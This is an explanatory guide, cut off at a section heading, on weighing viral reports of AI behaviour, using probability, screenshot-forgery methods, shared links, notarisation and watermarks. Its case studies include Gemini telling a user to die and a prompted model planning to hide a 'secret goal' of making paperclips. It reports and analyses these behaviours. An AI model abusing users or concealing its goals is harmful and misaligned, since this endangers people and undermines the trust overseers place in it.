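# How to judge reports of AI behaviour that spread online

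## What a report of AI behaviour claims, and how evidence bears on it

A report of AI behaviour is an account, usually spread on social media, of an AI system doing something that surprised or alarmed somebody. It tends to come with a record offered as proof, such as a screenshot, email, post, conversation or log. People forge some of these records and stage others by instructing a system to misbehave and then leaving out the instruction. Other records show exactly what they seem to show. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how AI systems produce text, some elementary probability, and attention to which claim the record would prove.

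In March 2026 a user of an internet forum about AI asked how "legit" an email to Henry Shevlin was. Shevlin is a Cambridge philosopher who studies whether AI systems can be conscious. The email, which Futurism quoted that month, introduced its sender as Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The user thought that the email, if real, was mind-blowing and should alarm a lot of labs. Another commenter answered that it was probably legit and not all that surprising. When someone asked what "legit" meant, the user replied that it meant whether this had really happened, and added that anyone on Reddit can post any email and claim anything about it. A few comments later, the same user wrote that the question had obviously been whether the person running the AI was behind the email or the AI had acted spontaneously.

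The commenter who had asked for a definition had already separated these questions. The commenter thought that someone probably did receive an email from Claude, and that whether this was amazing depended on how far the AI had acted on its own. In either case, the commenter considered the email poor evidence of consciousness.

### Four questions inside one word

"Is it legit?" can be a question about any of four things. The first is authenticity, meaning whether the record is unaltered and comes from where people say it does. The second is attribution, meaning which model, company and operator produced the behaviour (the operator is the person or organisation that sets up and instructs a particular system). The third is autonomy, meaning how far the system chose the act without a human asking for it, approving it or editing it. The fourth is what the case shows about the system if everything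 else checks out.

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Even if the record is authentic and the email sits in Shevlin's inbox exactly as he posted it, a human could have typed every word in character, since anyone can write "I'm a large language model". If Claude did compose it, the operator may still have asked for a letter to a consciousness researcher, picked out Shevlin, or read and approved a draft. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* said above the story that the system had reached out "on its own", a claim about autonomy that the email's wording cannot establish. If nobody asked for anything of the kind, then a program that learned from an enormous amount of human writing about minds and machines wrote fluently about them unprompted. That is evidence of what such systems do when people leave them running, but it reveals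 rather little about whether they experience anything.

Showing that one reported incident is false also doesn't show that the AI never behaves that way. If a screenshot of a chatbot threatening its user is forged, the chatbot may still threaten users occasionally, and the forger may even have copied something true.

Because each answer depends on the ones before it, doubts accumulate. Let A stand for "the record is authentic", B for "the named model produced it" and C for "no human asked for it". The probability of all three together is

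$$P(A, B, C) = P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A, B)$$

In a hypothetical example, someone who is 90% sure of A, 90% sure of B given A, and 50% sure of C given both should give the whole claim a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40%. So a careful reader can believe that the email is real and that Claude wrote it, and still think the headline version is more likely false than true.

### How a reply arises

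Attribution and autonomy are hard to judge without some idea of where the text in a record comes from. A language model is a program that produces text, and nobody writes its replies, or rules for its replies, by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that these models learn from examples. When a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its many simple processing units. Over a vast amount of data, these adjustments enable the model to write poems or code. So when a model does something odd, the behaviour usually can't be traced to a particular line of code or to a programmer who intended it.

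*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases in the training of Anthropic's models and others like them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as news articles, novels and forum threads continue. Doing this well requires a grasp of how the people and characters in them, including fictional robots, talk and what they want. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust it so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful and accurate. On this account, the chatbot that the public talks to is a character whose lines the model is still predicting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work on Anthropic's models, say they are unsure how complete the account is, but its description of the mechanics is standard.

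When someone sends a message, the model receives one long text. At the top there are often hidden instructions, which the model gets and a reader of the record does not see: a system prompt from the operator, the user's saved preferences, a memory file, a description of the personality the model should adopt. Then comes the visible conversation. The text ends where the Assistant's turn begins. From all this the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of a reply made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is therefore

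$$P(\text{reply}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid \text{hidden instructions, conversation, } x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The hidden instructions stand in every factor of that product. In a screenshot they stand nowhere.

Marks and his co-authors give an example that shows how much this can matter. They asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, what made it different from other AI assistants, but they had already written the start of the model's private reasoning: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned how to keep the goal hidden, and then gave the user a bland, friendly reply. Making paperclips is the stock example of a goal that leads an AI to take over the world, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have instilled it. They think the model was more likely filling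 in what an AI with a secret goal would say in a story. A screenshot cropped to the continuation would be an authentic record of a correctly named model, but it would mislead readers because it would leave out the words the researchers had supplied.

The same request can also get different replies by chance, because the software draws each token at random, and replies can vary even when the operator switches that randomness off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download, with the software set to take the most probable token every time. This produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace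 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that. They differed because a server handles many people's requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up figures, which slightly changes the rounding. When the engineers rewrote the software so that the order no longer depended on how busy the server was, all 1,000 replies were identical.

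A single failed attempt to reproduce a reply is therefore weak evidence that it was forged. Someone who had seen the "New York City" version and tried once to get it again would have had about a 99% chance of failing, even though the reply was real.

### What changes with an agent

A chatbot replies to the user and does nothing more until the user writes again. In an agent, software carries out commands in the model's text, such as sending an email, opening a web page or running a program. The software then adds the result to the model's next input, and the model writes again. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the task is over. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of such systems, uses "AI agent" to mean something built on a language model that can plan and act toward goals over multiple iterations. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition.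 OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model directing its own process and use of tools.

The word "agent" reveals little about how autonomous a system was at a given time. *Agents of Chaos* borrows a six-level autonomy scale, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and places its own agents at about level 2. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files without help, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to a human, an ability that defines level 3.

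An agent's acts are easier to authenticate and attribute than a chatbot's because they leave traces outside the conversation, on mail servers and in code repositories, where other people can look for them. Autonomy is harder to judge, because the sentence that led to a strange email may be in a file the operator wrote weeks earlier, or on a web page the agent read that morning, and neither will appear in the email. The wording of reports can also mislead, since "The AI decided to write to me" sounds like a finding about autonomy when it may only mean that an email arrived. *Agents of Chaos* also uses words such as "believed" and "refused", but states that they refer strictly to observable behaviour and to what the agents reported about themselves.

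### How much a piece of evidence should move the odds

Evidence rarely settles any of these questions outright. It shifts the odds, and Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, gives the size of the shift. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the odds form of the theorem is

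$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds that the claim is true before looking at the evidence. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how common true claims of this kind are. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that the evidence affects the result only through the likelihood ratio. A screenshot therefore gets no extra weight for being frightening.

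Here is a worked example, and every figure in it is invented. A screenshot shows a chatbot threatening a user. Call it genuine if the chatbot really did produce those words. Among startling screenshots of this sort, say, one in five is genuine, which gives prior odds of 1 to 4. The poster then supplies a shared link, a page on the website of the provider (the company that hosts the model and keeps its logs) that displays a conversation. Suppose that 27 of every 100 people with a genuine screenshot post a link that works, and that 3 of every 100 forgers do, because a forger can link to a real conversation, alter only the picture and trust that few people will compare the two. The likelihood ratio is 27 divided by 3, or 9:

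$$\frac{1}{4}\times 9 = \frac{9}{4}, \qquad \frac{9}{9+4}\approx 69\%$$

Next the provider checks its logs and confirms the conversation. Let that be 30 times as probable if the screenshot is genuine as if it is not. (A high figure makes sense here, since a company has little reason to confirm something embarrassing that did not happen. For a record that flattered the company it should be lower.)

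$$\frac{9}{4}\times 30 = \frac{270}{4}, \qquad \frac{270}{270+4}\approx 98.5\%$$

Few people could defend a prior of exactly 1 to 4, but the choice of prior matters less when the evidence is strong. For prior odds anywhere between 1 to 20 and even, the link alone gives a probability between 31% and 90%, so two reasonable people can still disagree. With the provider's confirmation as well, the range narrows to between 93% and 99.6%.

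On the same figures, a missing link is only weak evidence of a fake, though people often treat it as proof. If 27% of honest posters supply a link and 3% of forgers do, then 73% and 97% do not. The likelihood ratio for a missing link is 73/97, or about 0.75, which lowers the chance that the screenshot is genuine from 20% to 16%. If 90% of honest posters and 10% of forgers supplied links, a working link would still have a ratio of 9, but a missing one would have a ratio of 1/9 and lower the chance to below 3%. So missing evidence counts heavily only where one would have expected to find it, and many people have private reasons for not publishing a whole conversation.

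Multiplying the 9 by the 30 assumes that the link and the confirmation are independent given the claim. That is, once we suppose the screenshot is genuine, or suppose it is forged, the working link doesn't change how probable the confirmation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the outcomes of separate experiments usually meet this condition. However, people's online statements about the same picture often fail to meet it. If the "confirmation" came from an employee who never opened the logs and only clicked the link, a link good enough to fool the public would probably have fooled the employee too. The confirmation would then be nearly as probable for a forged screenshot as for a genuine one. Its ratio, given the link, might be 2 instead of 30, which would lower the result from 98.5% to 82%.

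The most common mistake is to count repetitions of a report as independent evidence. Suppose ten websites write up the screenshot, and a write-up by a journalist who had investigated it would have a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten independent investigations would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise a 20% probability to 99.6%. If nine of the sites copied the tenth, the one investigation raises it only to 33%. If the tenth site only embedded the original post, none of the sites investigated and the probability stays at 20%.

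A calculation like this also compares only the possibilities someone included. "Genuine or forged" leaves out the staged conversation, in which the chatbot produced the threat because the user had given it hidden instructions to play a villain. A staged conversation would also have a working link, and the provider's logs would confirm it, so both pieces of evidence have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between "staged" and "unprompted". They make it almost certain that the screenshot is authentic, but they barely change the odds of "unprompted" against "staged". Changing those odds requires evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as the full set of instructions.

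### What going viral does to the base rate

Most people meet records of AI behaviour because other people shared them, and sharing is not a random sample. Take 100,000 posts about AI systems doing odd things, and suppose (again with invented figures) that 1% are forged. That makes 1,000 forgeries and 99,000 genuine posts. Let one genuine post in 1,000 go viral, and let forgeries do so 20 times as often. Then 99 genuine posts and 20 forged ones go viral, and the share of forgeries among the posts that everybody sees is

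$$\frac{20}{20+99}\approx 17\%$$

Forgeries make up one in a hundred of all posts but one in six of those that go viral, because a forged post is 20 times as likely to go viral as a genuine one. Going viral is therefore evidence of forgery, with a likelihood ratio of 20.

The factor of 20 is made up, but the direction is plausible. A forger can write whatever will spread best, while someone with a genuine conversation is limited to what the model said. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) cites earlier research that found false news to be more novel, surprising and sensational than true news, features that draw attention at the expense of accuracy. Attention also affects which genuine records spread, favouring the one strange reply over the thousands of dull ones and the cropped picture over the full conversation.

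In the example, 83% of the viral posts are still genuine, so the fact that a post went viral is not enough reason to dismiss it. Someone whose prior odds already come from experience with viral screenshots should not apply the factor of 20 again, because those odds already include it.

### The two ways of being wrong

Believing a forged report spreads a false idea of what AI systems do and can harm a company or person who did nothing wrong. Dismissing a true report leaves a real fault in place, perhaps in a system that millions of people use, and discourages other witnesses from coming forward. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, believing a report is the better bet when it is more likely true than false. If missing a true report would do nine times as much harm as chasing a false one, a 10% chance that the report is true is enough to justify looking into it.

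Research on news suggests that people reject true reports more often than they believe false ones, although they worry more about believing false ones. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles in which a total of 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had already refuted. Participants told the two apart well, rating true items 1.12 standard deviations higher. But they were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so on balance they erred toward doubt. This tendency was 0.78 standard deviations stronger for news that didn't suit their politics, and there was no sign of it for news that did. Chat logs differ from news, and a good fake screenshot may be harder to spot than a false story that a fact-checker has refuted. Still, people with firm opinions about AI, in either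 direction, are probably also more inclined to doubt reports that don't suit them.

General suspicion helps people who are embarrassed by true evidence. Once everybody knows that evidence can be fake, they can call it fake and hope to get away with it. This benefit has been known as the "liar's dividend" since Chesney and Citron wrote about it in 2019. Kellman (2025) reported a clear example in *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*. President Trump called a video of something flying out of a White House window "probably AI" after his own press team had indicated that it was real, and said he might "just blame AI" in future.

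Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, measured the effect of falsely calling a scandal fake in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that the story was fake. In the two experiments that compared text with video, the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when the scandal was presented as text. In one of them, 44% of those who read the text and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of fakery. Claiming the story was fake also worked better than apologising. When the scandal was presented as video, the claim mostly failed to raise support, though a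 version that blamed political opponents did so in the later experiment.

The contrast between text and video matters here because records of AI behaviour are nearly all text, or pictures of text. A company whose chatbot has said something dreadful, or an operator whose agent has done something reckless, is in the position where the politicians gained most. (Whether the public would give a company the same benefit of the doubt is another matter; the experiments were about politicians.)

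A denial is still evidence, though, and has a likelihood ratio. Suppose a company would always deny an embarrassing screenshot if it were forged, and would deny it nine times in ten if it were genuine. The ratio is 0.9, so a reader who was 69% confident that the screenshot was genuine after seeing the working link should now be 67% confident. A denial deserves more weight when it is specific enough for someone else to check, for instance when the company lets an outsider search its logs for the conversation and the outsider finds nothing.

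## Screenshots and shared conversation links

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The crude way is to paint over the words in an image editor. In early 2023, the consumer technology site MakeUseOf put a real ChatGPT conversation next to a doctored one and estimated that the edit took five minutes and basic Photoshop skills. A cleaner way is to change the page's wording before taking the screenshot, using the browser tools that web developers use to inspect pages. This changes only the browser's copy of the page, not anything on the chatbot's server. The screenshot has the correct fonts, spacing and logo because the browser drew them, and software that looks for traces of image editing will find none because nobody edited the image. Image generators can also draw a plausible chat window from a written description.

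A genuine screenshot can still mislead people about who wanted the behaviour, because it leaves out the hidden instructions and any messages outside the frame.

A startling screenshot may still be real, and fakes often circulate beside real failures of the same product. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for everyone in the United States, and within days people were posting screenshots of terrible answers. In a blog post on May 30, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged that some were real, including advice to use glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. She also wrote that a large number of the screenshots were fake, including dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. The New York Times had reported the depression answer as real and had to correct its article.

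Reid advised people who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. But Google was switching off bad summaries for particular searches while the story was spreading. If the search showed no bad summary a day later, the screenshot could have been fake, or Google could have removed a real summary.

### Checks that anyone can make

The first person to post a picture is the most likely to have the rest of the conversation. In a guide to fake Twitter screenshots for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Shayan Sardarizadeh, who reports on disinformation for BBC Monitoring, recommends a reverse image search, which uses a search engine to find other copies of a picture. This may lead to the source, or to a fact-check from the last time the same fake spread. The first poster can answer questions, and their history may show a motive. The search can miss the original when people have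 cropped the picture or copied it out of a private group, because the oldest copy the search engine has indexed may be far from the first. The poster may also not answer, which is weak evidence of anything, since many honest people ignore messages from strangers after a post goes viral.

The next step is to check whether the original post is still online. Sardarizadeh demonstrated this with a fake BBC tweet about President Biden resigning. The fake was dated September 7, but a search of the real account found no tweets containing "Biden" between August 24 and September 21. If the account's owner might have deleted the post, an archive such as the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, may still have it. Archives cover famous accounts fairly well but miss a lot from obscure ones.

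A September 2026 case unrelated to AI shows why an archived copy matters. Asianet Newsable's *McDonald's India's 'Unpaid Intern' Post Sparks Buzz, Company Responds With Meme* reported that a post about an unpaid intern had appeared on the company's official X account and quickly vanished. The company replied that it had never posted it and that the image contained clear discrepancies. Readers can't tell which version is true by checking the account afterwards, because it would look the same whether the post was deleted or never existed.

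This check isn't possible for most chatbot screenshots, because the conversation happened in a private account and had no public page to archive. It works for AI systems that post in public, such as those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The window itself may contain mistakes. A screenshot might include a model's name from before the model came out, or a button from a later redesign. MakeUseOf suggested looking for mismatched fonts and misplaced parts of the interface, which was good advice when most forgers worked by hand. A real mismatch is strong evidence of forgery, though companies do try out new designs on a fraction of their users, and phones and computers display different layouts. A perfect match is worth almost nothing, because anyone who edits the page in a browser gets the layout right without trying. (MakeUseOf also suggested asking the chatbot the same question,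 though one failure proves little.)

If the screenshot has passed the earlier checks, it makes sense to ask the poster for the whole conversation, along with their custom instructions and saved memories. More screenshots add little. A screen recording is better if the poster reloads the page and then scrolls from the first message to the last, because reloading fetches the text from the server again and discards any changes made in the browser. This still isn't proof, because a browser add-on can make the same changes again after the reload. Most chatbots also let users download their history, but users can edit the file before sharing it.

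The last source to check is the company. The provider has the logs, and for a branded chatbot the operator may have them too. Companies sometimes confirm embarrassing screenshots. In February 2026 Reddit users shared examples of Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, talking about its mother without any prompting. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), Woolworths said the behaviour probably came from human efforts to make Olive more personable, and removed that part of the script. The screenshots were real, but people had apparently written the remarks about a mother. The parcel company DPD also accepted that its chatbot had sworn at a customer in January 2024, and blamed a faulty update. How far to trust companies' accounts is a larger subject, but two cases involving restaurant chains in 2026 help to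 illustrate it.

### The Chipotle and McDonald's chatbots

In March 2026 a picture spread online that showed Pepper, the customer service chatbot of the burrito chain Chipotle, answering programming questions. CX Foundation traced it to a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, which its article lists among tools for testing AI agents. Someone in that business benefits from stories about chatbots going wrong, but is also more likely than most people to try odd questions on a chatbot and find a real fault, so the motive is weak evidence for or against the post. CX Foundation treated the post as genuine and said Chipotle had since fixed the problem, but gave no source for the fix.

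Chipotle then denied it. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) quoted an email from Sally Evans, the company's external communications manager, who wrote that the viral post was Photoshopped and that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". ("Gen AI" is generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes language models.) CIO asked her what Pepper did use and why the company thought the image was fake, and also messaged the apparent original poster, but neither replied. CIO did get Amazon's chatbot to do something similar, which showed that a company's shopping assistant could do this but not that Pepper had.

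Evans made one claim about a picture, which only someone with the original file or the logs could check, and another about what Pepper could do, which anyone could test by opening the chatbot. A company takes a risk when it makes a claim that strangers can test, so the second claim deserved some weight when she made it. It also fitted what people knew of Pepper. Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app demand* (2025) had described Pepper as one of Chipotle's uses of AI, but its job was answering guests' questions, which older software can do by matching a question to a prepared answer.

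By June the second claim looked doubtful. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that Pepper had been answering programming questions since March, that two developers had found a way to use it from outside Chipotle's website, and that one of them had connected it to a coding tool as a joke. Chipotle then changed its system to stop this. According to the project's own page, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), Pepper could write code, was "still live", and ran on IPsoft's Amelia software. Amelia predates the current generation of chatbots, but later versions use language models, and Evans never answered the question about which technology Pepper ran on.

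Gizmodo published no comment from Chipotle and described no test of its own, so this evidence has gaps. Chipotle's change to the system doesn't fill them, because a company would probably block outsiders from running their own software through its chatbot whether or not the chatbot could program. The published project is stronger evidence. Its code was public, hundreds of people had marked it as a favourite and dozens had copied it, and if Pepper could only take burrito orders, the project would have failed for the first person who tried it. So Pepper could probably write code, and the second half of Evans's denial was probably wrong. The first half may still be right, because someone may have forged a picture of something that the chatbot really did.

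The McDonald's story followed in April. Posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that the company's support chatbot would debug Python code, and one of them told people to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. Fast Company reported that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source "familiar with the matter", whom the magazine did not name, told it that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the company believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent. (At least, the source described them as "believed to be fraudulent"; it isn't clear by whom.)

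Chipotle's denial was much stronger testimony than McDonald's. Evans, a named employee, made it in writing on the company's behalf, and it was specific enough to be proved wrong. The McDonald's denial reached the public second-hand, and nobody's reputation depended on it. It did mention an investigation, while Evans gave no grounds, but an investigation that finds no evidence could be anything from a thorough search of every log to one engineer asking the chatbot a few questions.

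The McDonald's debunking is still more likely to be correct, mostly because only one image circulated. If a free public chatbot would write code on request and 1.6 million people had heard about it (the view count in a summary quoted by Fast Company), many of them would have tried it and posted their own conversations. That is roughly what happened with Olive, where several people shared their own examples. One image copied many times is closer to what a forgery would produce. This argument would fail if a second, independent conversation turned up, or if hardly anyone had access to the chatbot.

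Both sides of the McDonald's argument also cited the Chipotle case as a precedent, although it is unsettled and doesn't support either side very well. Fast Company cited Evans's denial and treated the case as an earlier hoax of the same kind. The Croatian news site 24sata reported the McDonald's claim as fact in *McPROGRAMER McDonald's uveo AI chatbot za narudžbe, ljudi ga koriste za kodiranje*, an article marked as written with the help of AI, and cited Chipotle as an earlier case of the same fault.

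A good debunking uses at least two independent pieces of evidence. In June 2026 a rumour spread that McDonald's was testing a $1 charge for drive-through orders. Fact Crescendo's *McDonald's Is Not Testing a $1 Surcharge for Drive-Thru Orders* (2026) combined a direct denial from the company with strong evidence that someone had generated or manipulated the images. The faults in the images would still have been there if the company had lied. When the denials of the two chatbot stories came out, neither had this kind of independent support.

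### What a shared link establishes

A poster can most surely avoid this sort of argument by publishing a shared link. When a user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini presses the share button, the provider saves a copy of the conversation as it stands at a public web address. Anyone who opens the address gets the text from the provider's server, so changes the user made to the page in their own browser don't appear. A reader should check that the address belongs to the provider, read the conversation from the top, and compare its wording with the screenshot line by line. Some third-party services also host shared chats, but they may receive the text from the user's browser, where it could have been edited.

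A working link on the provider's site confirms that the words on the page are authentic and shows which company's chatbot produced them, but it can leave out much of the context. OpenAI omits a user's custom instructions and saved memories from shared ChatGPT conversations. A customised version of a chatbot may appear under its own name without the instructions its maker gave it. Chatbots also commonly let a user rewrite an earlier message or ask for a new reply, and a link normally includes only the version displayed when the user shared it. A shocking answer that someone got after forty failed attempts can therefore look like the chatbot's first reply.

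Two cases from late 2024 came with working links and turned out quite differently.

In September a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a conversation in which ChatGPT seemed to have spoken first, asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. When the user asked whether it had messaged first, ChatGPT said it had. The shared link also showed ChatGPT's question at the top, with nothing before it. Sceptics pointed out that a user could stage this by telling ChatGPT in the custom instructions to open with a question, then deleting the message that prompted it. Others took the post as a sign that OpenAI was testing a chatbot that contacts its users.

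If OpenAI's explanation is right, both groups were wrong. The company told Futurism that it had fixed a fault that made ChatGPT appear to start conversations. The fault occurred when the model tried to answer a message that had not sent properly and appeared blank. The model then gave either a generic reply or one that drew on its memory of the user. On this account, the record was authentic and nobody had staged it, but ChatGPT had not started the conversation. It was answering an empty message using a stored note about school, and the shared link showed neither the message nor the note.

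In November a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults. After a long run of ordinary questions and answers, Gemini told him he was a burden on society and asked him to die. His sister posted about it on Reddit, and the shared link let others read the whole conversation. In the visible messages, the student never asked for abuse. Much of his last message looked like text pasted from an online quiz. Some readers suspected that the stray word "Listen" in it was a sign of a hidden trick, but "Listen" is a likely label for a button that reads a question aloud.

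Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this was an example, and that the response had broken its policies and it had acted to prevent similar ones. This is strong evidence that Gemini wrote the message, because Google had the logs and every reason to blame the user if the logs justified it, and its statement to CBS didn't blame him. "Nonsensical" is an odd word for a message that was easy to understand, but it concerns why the message appeared, and Google and the student agreed that Gemini wrote it.

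People who don't post a link may have a good reason, such as privacy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared chats, after people's personal conversations appeared in Google's results. Many customer service chatbots also have no share button.

### Proving what a website sent

If a chatbot has no share button, the encryption built into every browser can't help a user prove to others what it wrote. When a browser opens a secure page, the website proves its identity with a certificate, and the two then agree on a set of secret keys. Each uses these keys to encrypt its own messages and to check that nobody has tampered with the other's. Because both sides hold the same keys, and nobody else does, the user can be sure that a message came from the website but can't prove it to a third person, since the user could have written it too.

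TLSNotary is an open-source project named after TLS, the standard that browsers use for this encryption. It avoids the problem by never letting the user hold all the keys during the conversation. The user picks a notary, which is a program that someone else runs. The user's computer and the notary each get a share of the session's keys, and neither share works alone. Together they send the request and process the reply using multi-party computation, which lets two computers calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. The notary doesn't see the text, and to the website the connection looks like an ordinary visit. Before the user's computer gets enough of the keys to forge anything, it must send the notary a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes what the transcript contains, and the notary signs it. The user can later publish the transcript, or parts of it with the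 rest blacked out, and anyone can check that it matches the signed fingerprint and came from the website.

DECO, a system from researchers at Cornell Tech, splits the keys in a similar way. In some newer designs, the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the website and keeps a copy. The user then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the copy contains certain words without revealing anything else about it.

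Users can often use these systems to notarise a startling reply even the day after it appeared, because most chatbots keep old conversations and send them again when the user reopens them. Users can also notarise the settings page that holds the custom instructions, though this only proves what the instructions were at the time of notarising.

The notary is the weak point, because a user who runs it, or whose friend does, can get a signature on anything. Users can also black out the request that produced the reply, just as they can crop it out of a screenshot. A notarised session proves only that the website sent certain words to a certain visitor, so a conversation staged with hidden instructions passes as easily as a spontaneous one. The larger problem so far is that almost nobody who posts a strange chatbot reply has heard of this method.

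It would be much simpler for providers to sign their transcripts. The provider would compute a fingerprint of the conversation and sign it with a private key. Anyone could then check the signature with the matching public key, even if the provider later deleted its logs or denied that the conversation took place. The fingerprint could also cover the hidden instructions without revealing them, so a user who later published a false set would be caught. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to offer this for ordinary conversations. The closest existing feature is probably the signature Anthropic attaches to Claude's private reasoning when developers use the model through their own software. When a developer sends the reasoning back, Anthropic's servers can use the signature to confirm that Claude wrote it, but outsiders can't use it to check a reply. Companies may be reluctant to do more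 because people would mostly use signed transcripts to prove embarrassing things about their products.

### Labels and watermarks in images

The tools that exist for images can only show how somebody made the picture. A provenance label is a signed record attached to an image file. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A camera or program that follows the standard computes a fingerprint of the image, records what it did, such as taking a photograph or generating a picture with AI, and signs both together. A viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If anyone has since changed the image without adding to the record, the fingerprints won't match.

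OpenAI has attached such labels to images from ChatGPT since early 2024. They are easily lost, because many social networks discard the extra data when someone uploads a picture, and a screenshot of a labelled image is a new file with no label. A missing label therefore means very little. A valid label can also mislead, because a camera that labels its photos will do so even for a photo of a doctored chat window, and the label certifies only that the camera took the photo.

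A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of images from the company's AI tools. These changes form a pattern that people can't see but a trained detector can usually find, often even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. If the detector finds the pattern in a supposed chat screenshot, Google's AI has generated or altered the picture. That is a reason to doubt the screenshot, though the poster may only have used an AI tool to blur out a name. If the detector finds nothing, someone may still have faked the screenshot with another company's image generator, with Photoshop or by editing a web page.

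Google also watermarks text from Gemini by slightly biasing the random draw that picks each token. In principle, this could show that the words in a screenshot came from Gemini even if the image has been altered. But the watermark is hard to detect in a short reply, and a long reply that carries it could still have answered a different request from the one shown.

### When the follow-up evidence is forged

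A hoax that SynthID exposed in January 2026 shows the risk of asking posters for more proof. Someone who claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company wrote on Reddit that its algorithm gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped offering well-paid orders to those who seemed to need the money most. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X. Jones (2026) reported in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets lent the allegations credibility.

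Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, a technology journalist, asked the poster for evidence, as a careful reader should. The poster first sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred. The next morning, the poster sent an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" across every page. The paper supported all the claims in the post, including some that did not belong in a paper about system design. Newton admits that it fooled him at first.

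Then he gave the badge to Gemini, which can check images for the SynthID watermark. Gemini reported that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company read the paper for him and found mistakes. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied that the post was about them or that they did anything it described.

Newton points out that for most of his career the paper would have seemed credible because it would have taken so long to fake. Suppose that half of all genuine insiders can supply an internal document. When forging one took a week of skilled work, perhaps one hoaxer in a hundred would have bothered, so an insider was 50 times as likely as a hoaxer to supply one, a likelihood ratio of 50. If half of all hoaxers will now do it because it takes a few minutes, the ratio is 1 and the document is worthless as evidence that the source is genuine.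 (These figures are invented, but forgery really has become that much quicker.) The same applies when someone backs up a screenshot of a chatbot with a second screenshot, a downloaded chat history or a photograph of their monitor, because all of it comes from the person whose honesty is in question.

Newton made more progress when he asked for things the source couldn't generate. When he asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the document, the source had nobody to suggest. After the watermark check, he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the account a few hours later.

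## Emails that say an AI sent them

An email is easier to check than a screenshot of a chat window because the mail servers it passes through add records that the recipient can show to other people. Those records cover only part of the email's history, though. First, a person or an AI writes the text. Then a program sends it, which could be an agent's own software or an ordinary mail app used by a person. The message leaves from an account at some domain (the part of the address after the @ sign). Finally, the recipient decides what to publish, usually only a picture of the text.

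It is easy to confuse writing an email with sending it. If a student asks Claude for a letter to a philosopher, pastes it into Gmail and signs it "Claude", a language model wrote the letter but the student sent it. An AI agent can also send a letter that its operator typed.

### What a mail server signs

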